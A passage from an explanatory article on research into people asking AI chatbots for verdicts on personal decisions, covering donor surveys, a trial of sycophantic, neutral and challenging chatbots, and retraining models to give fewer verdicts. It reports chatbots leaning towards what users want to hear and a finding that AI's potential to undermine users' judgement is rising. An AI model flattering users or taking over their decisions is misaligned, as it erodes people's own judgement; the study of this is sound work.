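The donors misjudged their own habits. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. They ranked asking for a decision third, though it was the most common, and asking for help with a moral judgement second, though it was nearly the rarest. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they meant to ask for fewer verdicts. When asked how an AI should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and support for their own thinking, 22 leaned towards support, and 6 leaned towards direction. One donor handed over decisions mainly under stress and took them back when life returned to normal, which is a reasonable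 way to use an adviser.

These people already used AI heavily for personal matters and agreed to share their histories, so the figures don't describe everyone. Cheng and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice or became a worse judge. Asking for a verdict can even help a person think. People who toss a coin often learn from their reaction what they wanted, and someone who is disappointed when a chatbot tells them to take the job has learned something too. But a chatbot, unlike a coin, gives reasons and can lean towards what the person seems to want to hear. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary of the 1.5 million conversations discussed earlier, reports that the potential for AI to undermine users' own judgement appears to be increasing.

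People seem to ask a chatbot for verdicts more often when it takes a strong line, whether sycophantic or challenging. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week trial of sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI. Requests for verdicts made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the neutral one. The difference is small, but the trial assigned people at random, so the AI's behaviour probably caused it.

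Cheng and colleagues then trained four small models to give fewer verdicts, and asked 198 people to compare the new answers with the originals. People preferred the new answer 46% of the time, but when asked which answer would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the new one 53% of the time. The second figure is not reliably different from an even split, but the rise of about seven points is unlikely to be chance. An automated reward model also gave the lowest quality scores to the models that gave the fewest verdicts, partly because they asked more clarifying questions. Training a chatbot on people's overall preferences or on the reward model's scores would therefore teach it to decide for people, even if no one had decided that it should.
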